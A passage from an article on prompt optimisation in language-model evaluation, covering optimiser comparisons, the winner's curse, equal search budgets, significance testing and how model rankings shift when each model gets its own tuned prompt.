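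Some 2026 methods optimise more than a prompt's wording. They edit the whole harness, which is the program around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control code. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads the program and the records of earlier tests and proposes changes, which a fixed loop then evaluates. In VeRO, the agent runs the whole search and decides what to test. An evaluator who uses such an optimiser is comparing whole systems and can no longer credit a gain to the prompt. Among methods that change only text, *p1* (2026) lists the newer POLCA alongside TextGrad and GEPA, and GEPA was still one of the main methods Chen tested in November 2026.

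### Gains and costs

Agrawal and colleagues compared optimisers on six tasks, and Chen later repeated much of the comparison. The tasks include HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, HoVer, which involves checking claims against several documents, and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Chen added a plain optimiser in the style of APE. It shows the optimiser model a few random examples, asks for a prompt, scores it, and keeps the best, without criticism or evolution. These are the averages for GPT-4.1 mini, with gains in points over the unoptimised prompt:

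| Method | Gain (Agrawal and colleagues) | Gain (Chen) | Calls per task (Chen) | Cost per task (Chen) | Prompt length in tokens (Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 3,936 | $10.84 | 1,835 |
| TextGrad | 6.1 | – | – | – | – |
| GEPA | 12.2 | 10.9 | 3,936 | $11.34 | 1,527 |
| Plain optimiser | – | 10.9 | 1,761 | $7.70 | 357 |

GEPA clearly beat MIPROv2 in both studies, which matters because Agrawal and colleagues were testing their own method. The tie with the plain optimiser is more surprising but less certain. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and almost 5 higher on a set of mathematics problems, while the plain optimiser scored higher on HoVer, IFBench and a privacy task. On HoVer, Chen first ran the plain optimiser with a small budget, which gave a score of 45.7%, and then reported a run with a budget as large as GEPA's, which gave 54.7%. With the lower score,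 the plain optimiser's average would have been about 1.5 points below GEPA's. The results also come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

Still, a method that costs less and writes prompts a quarter as long came close to the best one. Chen found something similar for reinforcement learning, which trains the optimiser model during the search. On classification tasks with a small Gemma model, removing the training changed accuracy by less than half a point and cut the cost by about two thirds. On MMLU and open-ended tasks, the training added about two points. An evaluator who wants to justify an elaborate optimiser should probably run a simple one first.

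Optimisation also lowered some scores, which the averages don't show. With Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2 lowered the score on competition mathematics from 27.3% to 20.0%. A variant of GEPA that merges prompts from different lines of descent was the best method on GPT-4.1 mini in the first study. But with Qwen3 8B it lowered the IFBench score from 36.9% to 28.2%, and Chen saw almost the same drop.

### When a search adds nothing

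The largest gain in the GEPA study was on HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1 mini went from 38% to 69%. For one step of the HotpotQA system, the base prompt was only an instruction to turn a question and a summary into a search query. GEPA added that the first search had already found some of the documents and that the new query should look for the missing ones, which nothing in the base prompt indicated. An exam question, by contrast, usually contains everything the model needs, so an optimised prompt has less to add.

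The results of Aali and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3 Mini, on seven benchmarks made up mostly of exam-style questions and calculations. Scores averaged 60.5% with the default prompt and 61.4% with the same instruction in DSPy's format. Asking for chain-of-thought reasoning raised the average to 66.2%. With BFRS and MIPROv2, which also used chain-of-thought, it was 66.3%, so the search added practically nothing.

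Some individual results were worse. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with the default prompt, 68.5% with chain-of-thought and 56.5% with MIPROv2. GEPA did better than plain chain-of-thought for only two of the six models, and for Llama it scored slightly below the default. MMLU-Pro was a hard test for the optimisers, though, because they had only 70 tuning examples. On IFEval, another test of following instructions, prompt search did help a small Qwen model, which scored 75.3% with chain-of-thought, 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2.

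Melcer and colleagues found that the simplest kind of optimisation, in which a model rewrites the prompt without seeing any data, could help depending on the instruction. Telling the model to reword the prompt without changing its meaning brought no significant gain, but telling it to improve the prompt helped on two of their three tasks. Criticism based on real responses did better than this on two of the three.

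The value of a small gain depends partly on how much the prompt costs to use. The most expensive search by Aali and colleagues cost less than $10, but the firm that uses the prompt pays for its length on every query. Compared with the default, chain-of-thought added 164 tokens, BFRS 1,741 and MIPROv2 1,816. At $3 per million input tokens, the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Melcer and colleagues ran their tests, a million queries would cost about $490 more with chain-of-thought and $5,450 more with MIPROv2.

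Optimised prompts can also make responses longer. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on HotpotQA with a limit of 200 tokens per response. Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but the new prompts led the model to reason before giving the answer in the required format, and 13.9% to 47.0% of responses hit the limit before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, responses were no longer cut off before the answer, and accuracy rose further. An evaluator who keeps a tight limit set for the default prompt may therefore underrate an optimised one.

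A prompt that works on one benchmark often does not help on another or with another model. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) looked for patterns in the edits that optimisers make. Edits that made the prompt more complex tended to be associated with lower scores in mathematics and on questions that need several facts. Edits that asked for step-by-step work were associated with higher scores in logic. The analysis is observational, so the edits may not have caused the differences.

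### The choice of optimiser model

An optimiser model may write prompts that suit its own family. Yang and colleagues let several models write prompts for two Google models, and reported the best accuracy on GSM8K for each pair:

| Optimiser model | PaLM 2-L under test | text-bison under test |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, instruction-tuned | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| Same model as the one under test | 79.9% | 68.5% |
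| GPT-3.5 | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | 62.7% |

Both models did best with a prompt written by a model from their own family, and worst with one from GPT-4, which was probably the most capable prompt-writing model in the table. This is only weak evidence that sharing a family helps. GPT-3.5 wrote a better prompt for text-bison than the instruction-tuned PaLM model did, although text-bison is a PaLM model. The GPT models also wrote much longer prompts, so the Google models may simply do better with short ones. Each figure is the score of the best of several prompts on the test questions, so small differences are unreliable.

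More recent evidence suggests that an optimised prompt can keep most of its benefit when used with a model from another family. Agrawal and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini with prompts that Qwen3 8B had written for itself. These prompts raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for the prompts it had written for itself. The 3.2-point difference could come from a mismatch between the families or from Qwen3 8B writing worse prompts, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

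Models certainly differ in their skill at optimising. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reported limitations of small models in this role, and in August 2026 HarnessOpt-Bench measured the differences among much stronger ones. Ursekar and colleagues asked five models to improve the harness of a weaker model on four tasks, such as answering questions about business documents and working in a command line. Each optimiser model worked through three different coding tools and had three attempts with each, which made 180 runs. It could test its changes on tuning items within a fixed budget, but never saw the evaluation set. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

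g = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Claude Opus 5 ranked first of the five optimisers and GPT-5.6 Terra last, while Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were too close to separate. On the business documents, the model under test began at 34%. Using the same coding tool, Opus 5 and Terra achieved average g values of 0.67 and 0.26, which correspond to final scores of about 78% and 51%. Both optimisers worked on the same model, so an evaluator who saw only the final scores could easily mistake a difference between optimisers for a difference between models.

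The optimisers could change tools and code as well as prompts, so the gap for prompts alone may be smaller. The starting point also mattered. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the average g was 0.31 from a starting harness that scored zero, 0.16 from one that scored 48%, and 0.02 from one that scored 60%. A large gain can therefore mean the starting point was poor. On three of the four tasks, the finished harnesses kept only part of their gain when Ursekar and colleagues tried them on other models.

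GEPA relies on detailed records of failure, but in HarnessOpt-Bench, optimisers that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation results tended to achieve less. Optimisers that changed more kinds of component tended to achieve more. These are only correlations, and the optimisers already had a short summary of each item's result, which may have been enough.

Models are also quickly getting better at optimising prompts. In both model families that Ursekar and colleagues followed over eight months, the latest release was a clearly better optimiser than the first. Two equally good models tested a year apart may therefore score differently with optimised prompts, because a better model wrote the newer prompt.

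If each model writes its own prompts, the scores reflect skill at writing prompts as well as skill at the task. That may be fair for a firm that would use models this way, but it is misleading for one whose own engineers write the prompts. If one model writes the prompts for all, models related to it may have an advantage. A reasonable compromise is to search with two optimiser models from different families and keep the better prompt for each model under test. This requires roughly twice as much searching, and the difference between the two results gives some idea of how much the scores depend on which model wrote the prompt.

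## Running a fair comparison: separate data, equal search and statistical tests

An evaluator who has chosen an optimiser still has to handle the data, the search budget and the statistics in a way that doesn't favour one model. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the models, the search budget, the number of searches and the statistical test.
2. Divide the items into sets that have nothing in common.
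3. Search for each model's prompt on the tuning set, several times and with the same budget.
4. Fix the prompts, then run every model on the evaluation set with its optimised prompt and with the default.
5. Test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

The first step is preregistration, and *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) provides a protocol for it. Hu and Tang (2026) did this well in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They fixed five hypotheses in a dated document before the first of 336 runs and listed their later deviations from it. After seeing the first results of another experiment, they extended it from four searches to eight and labelled the combined tests exploratory.

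### Splitting the items

NAAIMES recommends three sets of items. The exploratory set has perhaps two to five items, which the evaluator uses to try things by hand and read the responses. The tuning set has 70–80% of the items, and the evaluation set has the other 20–30%. Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set until they have finished tuning. NAAIMES calls failing to separate the data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

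For details of the split, NAAIMES refers to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which also calls for a proper baseline, a pilot study and precautions against data leakage. Leakage occurs when information about the evaluation items reaches the search, and it can happen even if no item is in both sets. For example, if two questions are about the same passage, a prompt tuned on one may contain hints for the other, so both belong in the same set.

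NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. On MMLU, 300 tuning items, enough for most optimisers, would be only 2% of the test questions. On a benchmark with 200 items, the recommended split leaves about 50 for evaluation. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error of the score, its typical distance from the score on an unlimited supply of similar items, is then 5.7 points. That may be enough for a rough estimate of one model's ability, but it's too imprecise to rank several good models. An evaluator who wants a ranking should probably give the optimiser as few items as it needs and keep the rest for evaluation.

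### Why the winning prompt's tuning score is too high

Suppose a search produces 16 candidate prompts, and the model's true accuracy is 80% with every one of them. The evaluator scores each on 100 items, so the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points

Some candidates will score above 80% by luck and others below. If their errors are independent and roughly follow a normal curve, the highest of 16 scores will on average be 1.77 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore appear to be about 87% accurate (80 + 1.77 × 4), but would average about 80% on new items.

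Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It doesn't require the model to memorise anything, since a prompt search doesn't change the model's weights. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises social scientists who use models to label documents to keep separate data, because choosing the highest score favours prompts that were lucky in the sample.

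In practice the inflation is usually smaller than seven points, because all 16 candidates answer the same items. An easy sample raises every score together, which doesn't affect which candidate wins. Rewrites of the same instruction also tend to get the same items right. If half of the variance is common to all the candidates, the part that differs between them has a standard deviation of 4 × √0.5 = 2.8 points, and the winner appears to score about 85%. Half is a realistic share. When Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, the part specific to each candidate made up about 44–60% of the noise in its measured gain.

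More tuning items also help. With 400 items and independent errors, the winner would appear to score 83.5%. Hu and Tang measured the effect of tuning-set size in GEPA. They ran it on a small current model, Qwen3.5-4B, with 16 items for choosing between prompts, and then scored the result on 600 others. These are the average gains over five runs:

| Task | Gain on the 16 tuning items | Gain on 600 new items |
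|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 tuning items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. (GEPA's published gains don't have this problem, because Agrawal and colleagues measured them on separate test items.)

If an evaluator has already finished a search without setting items aside, Hu and Tang suggest scoring the first and last prompts on 64 items that the search never used. In their experiments, this took a tenth of the search budget and removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

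### Choosing a winner on the evaluation set

Keeping a separate evaluation set doesn't help if the evaluator also uses it to choose between prompts. Suppose six optimisers each produce a prompt for model A, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. The evaluator scores all six on 100 evaluation items and reports the best score. If the prompts' errors are independent, that score will be about 85% on average. If model B had the same true accuracy but only one prompt, A would appear to lead by about five points on average.

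Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested whether this kind of luck could explain a reported best score. The task was to detect toxic comments that mention groups of people. For each group they averaged the model's accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments, and the score was the lowest of these averages. They compared the original prompt with 36 others: 25 from optimisers and 11 with a one-line change. The best of these scored 1.9 points higher than the original.

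They used a method called the Reality Check to estimate how large the best gain would be by luck alone. They drew a new sample from the test items 4,000 times, with replacement, so that some items appeared more than once and others not at all. In each sample, they calculated every prompt's gain and subtracted its gain on the original test items, which left only the noise. They then recorded the largest of the 36 results. The average was 2.7 points, which is the gain expected from the best of 36 useless prompts. The best real prompt had gained less than that. On another benchmark, MultiNLI, the best gain passed the test. The Reality Check needs no extra model calls, because it reuses the scores the evaluator already has.

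An evaluator who must choose between finalists can also split the evaluation set, use one half to pick the winner and the other half to score it, and average the results over many random splits. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this and several alternatives with 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. Choosing and scoring on the same items gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

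Much of that gap is not luck, though. The reference is the expected score when prompts are picked from the shortlist at random with a slight preference for better ones, so that a prompt scoring ten points higher gets about a tenth more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a good prompt should beat it. Comparing the same-data scores with those from ten random splits gives a better estimate of the inflation, at 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method. Even that may be slightly too high, because choosing a prompt on half the items is less reliable.

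The choice of reference also affects the paper's claim that correct reporting can reverse the decision to tune. The model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with the default prompt. After one of the searches, it scored 21.4% with same-data reporting, 21.1% with repeated splits and 19.3% with the method that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Judging by the last figure, tuning seems to have done harm, but a firm that deployed the best prompt could expect to do better than the default.

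### What counts as an equal search

If one model gets a longer prompt search than another, its lead may come from the extra searching. But a search uses several resources, and giving the models equal amounts of one can mean they use unequal amounts of another.

Suppose model A writes 500 tokens per response and model B writes 2,000, and each candidate prompt is tested on 50 items. A search limited to 3 million tokens can test 120 prompts for A but only 30 for B. If the search instead tests 120 prompts for each model, B uses four times as many tokens, though the two searches cost the same if B's tokens are a quarter of the price. For a general ranking, an equal number of prompts is probably the easiest rule to defend, since it doesn't penalise a model for writing at length. A buyer may prefer equal spending. Either way, the report should give the number of prompts, the tokens and the cost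 for each model, so that readers can see which model had the advantage.

The evaluator also has to decide how to divide the budget between finding prompts and testing them. Hu and Tang gave GEPA 1,000 calls and either 16 or 256 items for choosing between prompts. With 256 items, the search found three candidates and made a tenth as many revisions as with 16. When they extended the budget to 2,250 calls, the search found 9 candidates with the larger set and 91 with the smaller one, but the real gains on TREC were almost the same, at 19.0 and 18.5 points. MIPROv2, which writes its instructions before testing them, gained 11.4 points with the larger set and 5.8 with the smaller one. The evaluator should at least use the same division for every model.

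A prompt that helps one model may not help another, so it is risky to save money by running one search and giving its result to every model. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly helped Gemma 3 12B on the language or group it had been worst at, and tried them on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains held on either model, and some became significant losses. Agrawal and colleagues had more success moving prompts between models, so transfer can work, but it would be unwise to assume it in a comparison.

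Human effort is the hardest thing to equalise. An engineer who has worked with A for a year will write a better starting prompt for it and will notice sooner when the scorer misreads its answers. A token budget doesn't account for that experience. The evaluator can limit the problem by using the same starting prompt for every model and setting a fixed amount of time for repairs. NAAIMES also calls for a record of every iteration, including what changed, why, and how it affected the results. This at least lets an outsider check whether A went through forty iterations and B only three.

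### Reporting scores against budget

Researchers who train neural networks faced the same problem before prompt optimisers existed. A network's accuracy depends on settings such as the learning rate, and people who introduce a new network may tune it more carefully than its rivals. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected score of the best setting as a function of the number tried. If an evaluator has tried settings at random, the estimate for n trials is

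E(best of n) = Σ v · (F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ)

The sum is over the observed scores v. F(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and G(v) is the share that scored less than v. The difference in brackets is the probability that v is the highest of n random draws.

In the earlier example of two models and three prompts, A scored 70, 72 and 74, and B scored 60, 71 and 82. If we draw two of a model's scores at random with replacement, the better of the two is its lowest score with probability (1/3)² = 1/9, its middle score with probability 3/9 and its top score with probability 5/9. B's expected best score is therefore (60 + 3 × 71 + 5 × 82) / 9 = 75.9.

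| Prompts tried | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 72.9 | 75.9 |
| 3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |

A is ahead for someone who tries one prompt, but B is ahead for anyone who tries more. Dodge and colleagues found similar reversals in real experiments. A simple statistical classifier was better than a neural network at sorting film reviews into five grades when each had fewer than ten trials, but worse when they had more.

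Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula's estimates tend to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. The bias arises because the formula allows the same prompt to be drawn twice, which wastes a draw. In the example, averaging over every pair of different prompts gives 73.3 for A and 78.3 for B at a budget of two.

Both versions assume independent random trials, so neither suits most prompt optimisers. GEPA and OPRO build each new prompt on earlier results, so the evaluator has to run the whole search several times and record the best prompt at several points, such as after 250, 500 and 1,000 calls. The evaluator should plot scores from items outside the tuning set, because the winner's curse grows with the number of candidates and would make every curve rise even if the prompts were no better.

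Dodge and colleagues add a rule for published results with unequal budgets. If the model with the smaller budget wins, a larger budget would only have increased its lead, but a win for the other model could be due to either the model or its budget. For prompts, the rule works only if the search can return to an earlier prompt when a revision makes results worse. Dodge and colleagues also admit that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, and they focus on better reporting. Of 50 papers they sampled from a leading 2018 language-technology conference, only 10% gave the number of trials.

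### Repeating the search

Most optimisers make random choices, such as which failures to show the optimiser model, and a number called a seed determines these choices. A different seed can produce a different prompt and a different score, so one search per model gives only one sample of the scores that model could get.

Gains can vary widely between repeated searches. Hu and Tang had a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters improve its own instruction for TREC, and repeated the search with eight seeds. With 16 items for choosing between instructions, the average gain was 13.7 points (standard error 2.9), so the gains from individual searches typically differed from the average by about 8 points (2.9 × √8). With 256 items, the average gain was 24.2 points and the typical difference only 2. A comparison of two models with one search each and a small tuning set could easily produce the wrong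 winner, however many evaluation items it used.

If s is the standard deviation between searches, R the number of searches, and e the standard error from the evaluation items, then the standard error of a model's average optimised score is roughly

√(s²/R + e²)

With s = 3 points and e = 2 points, one search gives a standard error of 3.6 and five searches give 2.4. More evaluation items would reduce e but not s.

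A comparison should report the average score over seeds, because picking the best of five seeds again favours lucky scores. Most readers also want to know what score to expect if they tune a prompt for the model themselves, and the average estimates this. Zhang and colleagues likewise define their target as the expected score, on new items, of whatever prompt a search with a given budget returns. A firm that has already chosen the prompt it will ship needs that prompt's score instead.

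Few studies repeat their experiments many times. Marchenko and Somov mostly used three seeds and a single optimiser model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chen's comparison of optimisers used only single runs. Three seeds are enough to show that results vary, but they give only a rough idea of how much.

### Testing the difference between two models

The standard error of an accuracy p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For 80% accuracy on 400 items, the standard error is 2 percentage points and the interval runs from about 76% to 84%. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap, as evaluators sometimes do, ignores the fact that both models answered the same items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives standard errors for the paired difference as well as for single scores.

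Suppose A and B each answer 400 items with their own optimised prompts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 280 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 40 |

A scores 82.5% and B 77.5%. If these were results on different items, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be 2.8 points, and the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level. But the models agree on 320 of the items, which can't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the other 80. If the models were equally good, each should win about 40 of these. The test statistic is

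(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0

where b and c are the numbers of items that only A or only B got right. Equally good models would produce a value this large about 2.5% of the time, so the difference is significant. An exact version of the test, better when few items differ, gives about 3%.

McNemar's test applies to one fixed prompt per model. As Hu and Tang point out, its error rate no longer holds if the evaluator has picked the best of several prompts on the same items. With several searches per model, the evaluator can average each item's marks over the searches, subtract model B's average from model A's, and calculate a standard error from the spread of these differences. That standard error covers only the choice of items, so the evaluator also has to add the variation between searches, as in the formula above.

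The same arithmetic shows how many items a comparison needs. NAAIMES recommends such a calculation, called a power analysis, before the run. If two models disagree on a share q of the items, and their true difference is d, then an 80% chance of a significant result requires about

n = 7.85 · (q − d²) / d²

With q = 0.2, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 620 items, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 3,900. The 50 evaluation items left over from a 200-item benchmark would be enough to detect only differences of around 17 points or more. Many claims that one model beats another by a point or two on a small benchmark therefore rest on very little evidence, whether or not the prompts were optimised.

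### Testing a whole ranking

A ranking of 15 models contains 105 pairs. If all the models were equally good and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about five pairs would appear to differ. The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the level by the number of tests, so each pair is tested at 0.05 / 105, or about 0.0005. Holm's method is never stricter and often finds more differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 105, the next with 0.05 / 104, and so on, and stops at the first that fails.

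Neither method accounts for correlations between the tests. If A did well by luck, it will look good in all 14 of its comparisons, so there are fewer separate chances of error than there are tests. The max-t method estimates these correlations from the data. *Measured or Real?* used it for 210 intervals on a set of school science questions, and each interval extended 3.51 standard errors either side of the estimate. Bonferroni would have required about 3.67, and a single comparison 1.96.

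Readers often care more about a model's rank than about its comparison with any one other model. An evaluator can estimate an interval for the rank with the bootstrap, the resampling method behind the Reality Check. The evaluator draws a new set of items with replacement, ranks all the models on that set, and repeats this a few thousand times. If a model comes between second and fifth in the middle 95% of the rankings, its interval is 2–5. If each model has several searches, each round should also draw one search per model at random. The bootstrap can give misleading intervals for models that are almost tied. A more cautious method uses the corrected pairwise tests. If, out of 15 models, two are significantly better than model A and nine are significantly worse, then A's rank is between third and sixth.

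To measure how far a change of prompts has altered a ranking, the usual statistic is Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D in opposite orders, and n models,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D with the default prompt and B, A, C, D with optimised prompts. Five of the six pairs keep their order and one changes, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

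Ties need a different version, called tau-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking and T₂ the number tied only in the second. If C and D tie with optimised prompts, four pairs keep their order, one reverses and one is tied, so τ_b = 3 / √(5 × 6) = 0.55. The first formula would give 0.50. Ties are common on small benchmarks and when evaluators round scores, so evaluators should state which version they use.

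Tau counts a swap between first and second place the same as one between the last two, although readers care much more about the top of the ranking. Noise alone can also make nearly equal models swap places, which lowers tau even if the prompts had no effect on the ranking. A fair baseline is therefore the tau between two rankings made with the same prompts on different items, such as two random halves of the evaluation set. This baseline is somewhat too low because halves are noisier than the full set. Still, if the tau between the default and optimised rankings is 0.8 and the baseline is also 0.8, the evaluator has no good evidence that the prompts changed the ranking.

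### New questions and new prompts

All these calculations treat the items as a sample from a larger supply of similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST report AI 800-3), ask evaluators to say whether they intend this. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the uncertainty differs. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because a new set of questions might have suited the other model better. Claims that one model is better at a task are nearly always about generalised accuracy.

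For this purpose Keller and colleagues suggest generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple form,

log(P / (1 − P)) = a_i − d_j

P is the probability that model i answers question j correctly, a_i is the model's ability, and d_j is the question's difficulty. The formula resembles the one in PromptEval, with models in place of prompts. It is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution. In tests on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, the method's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from a plain average, with narrower intervals. However, the method needs extra assumptions, for instance about the distribution of the difficulties, and the intervals are less reliable if those assumptions are wrong.

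The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example in which a group of models scored about 83% on both a set of puzzles about tables and a set of logic questions. When a question was repeated, a model tended to be consistently right or consistently wrong on the tables, but its answers varied more on the logic questions. An evaluator can reduce the noise from repeated attempts by running each question several times, but only adding questions will reduce the noise from differences between questions. An evaluator comparing optimised prompts could also add a random term for each search to estimate how much of the variation comes from the optimiser, although this would need more than two or three searches per model.

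A ranking may also fail to hold for new prompts. *Measured or Real?* recommends reporting results separately for each setting of any prompt feature that the published result names, such as the number of examples in "two-shot accuracy". For unnamed features, such as the exact wording or the order of the options, it recommends averaging over several versions. It counts one model as better only if that model is significantly ahead in every named setting.

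The paper applied this rule to 270 pairs of models on four benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt and with two. In 221 pairs, the same model won in both settings. In 33, at least one setting had no clear winner. In the other 16, the winner depended on the setting. For example, on the science questions, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B without examples and 16.6 points ahead with two. Averaging over both settings would have given a single winner for 15 of these 16 pairs.

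Most of the reversals came from one model's trouble with one format, so they are less general than their number suggests. Fifteen of them involve Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy on the science questions with two examples rose from 67% to 89% when the examples came as earlier turns of a conversation instead of one block of text. The directions of the 221 clear results were fairly stable. When the analysis used only two of the four wordings, between 1.6% and 5.0% of its clear winners lost on the other two, depending on the benchmark. Complete rankings were much less stable. The intervals for the ranks covered every model's rank under the other two wordings in at most two of six such tests.

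The same rule fits optimised prompts quite well. Each named setting, such as "default" or "optimised with GEPA, 1,000 calls", needs its own results, averaged over seeds. If one model wins significantly in both settings, that is strong evidence that it is better. If model A wins with the default prompt and model B wins with optimised prompts, the evaluator should report both results and not average them.

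The statistical guarantee in *Measured or Real?* doesn't cover models with separately optimised prompts, because it requires every model to answer the same prompts. The paper tests the effect of using different prompts by comparing each model with itself, with half of the prompts on each side. The strict rule produced a false winner in 3.6% of these comparisons, and the rule that averages the settings did so in 18.7%. When each model has its own optimised prompt, the prompts always differ, and adding more test items can't separate their effect from the model's. A significant result then supports a claim about the model together with its prompt search, such as that B beats A on this task after 1,000 calls of GEPA.

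## What happened to rankings when each model had its own prompt

In four experiments, researchers have tuned prompts for several models and published enough scores to compare the models' rankings before and after tuning. Two of these, one by Sadjoli and colleagues and one by Aali and colleagues, used models released in 2024 and 2025. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models on correcting English learners' grammar. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on chess puzzles.

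| Study | Models | Tasks ranked | Prompt search | Test items per task | Searches per model and method | Kendall's tau, shared against tuned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadjoli and colleagues | 5 | 8 | TextGrad | 56 to 833 | 1 | 0.23 (mean) |
| Aali and colleagues | 6 | 7 | Best of five prompting methods | 308 to 1,000 | 1 | 0.75 (mean) |
| Karpo and Chernodub | 7 | 1 | Coding agent guided by a researcher | 1,312 | 1 | 0.33 |
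| Lesort and colleagues | 8 | 1 | Best of six optimisers | 559 | 3 | 0.86 |

Sadjoli and colleagues calculated tau themselves, and the other values are calculated from the published scores. In the most extreme case, the rankings with default and optimised prompts were nearly unrelated, while in the mildest only 2 of 28 pairs of models changed places. Some of these changes are noise between models that were almost tied.

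### Reversals on small test sets

In a study presented in July 2025, Sadjoli and colleagues called their models A to E for confidentiality. A, B and C are closed models, and D and E are open ones with 8 billion and 123 billion parameters. Three of the eight tasks were public: GSM8K, OpenbookQA and five subjects from MMLU. The other five came from SAP's business, such as extracting data from delivery notes and answering customers' questions about products. The study used TextGrad, with GPT-4o as the optimiser, to revise each model's instruction, and kept a revision only if it raised the score on a validation set of up to 100 items.

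These are the scores on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Model | Default prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| B | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| C | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| D | 81.3 | 93.0 |
| E | 81.3 | 88.7 |

D rises from joint third to first, and A falls from second to last. Of the ten pairs of models, five keep their order and four reverse it. The remaining pair, D and E, is tied with the default prompt only, so

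τ_b = (5 − 4) / √((5 + 4 + 1)(5 + 4)) = 1 / √90 = 0.105

Two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of about zero. But the default scores barely separated the models. On 300 items, the difference between two scores in this range has a standard error of about 3 points if the errors are independent, and the best and worst default scores are only 4.3 points apart. A paired test on the individual items might be more sensitive, but testing the widest of ten gaps also requires a stricter significance threshold.

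With optimised prompts, D leads A by 11 points, a large difference that did not show up with the default prompt. The lead is about four standard errors, far more than chance would produce. D's lead over B is 3.3 points and could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that D is the best of the five models.

OpenbookQA is similar. The ranking changed a lot (tau = −0.11), but most of the scores were close together. Four of the five models scored between 95.0% and 97.4% with the default prompt, and all five scored between 94.8% and 97.2% when each had its own prompt. The only change that would matter to a buyer is A's rise from 66.4% to 96.8%.

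The business tasks had larger shifts and even smaller test sets. When the models acted as consultants on the company's products, C fell from first to last (tau −0.40), on 74 questions marked by GPT-4o. On 96 delivery notes, B's score rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, passing both A and C, and sampling error can't plausibly explain that. But when the models sorted requests to a digital assistant, the scores hardly moved and tau was 0.95. Overall, the leader changed on at least five of the eight tasks.

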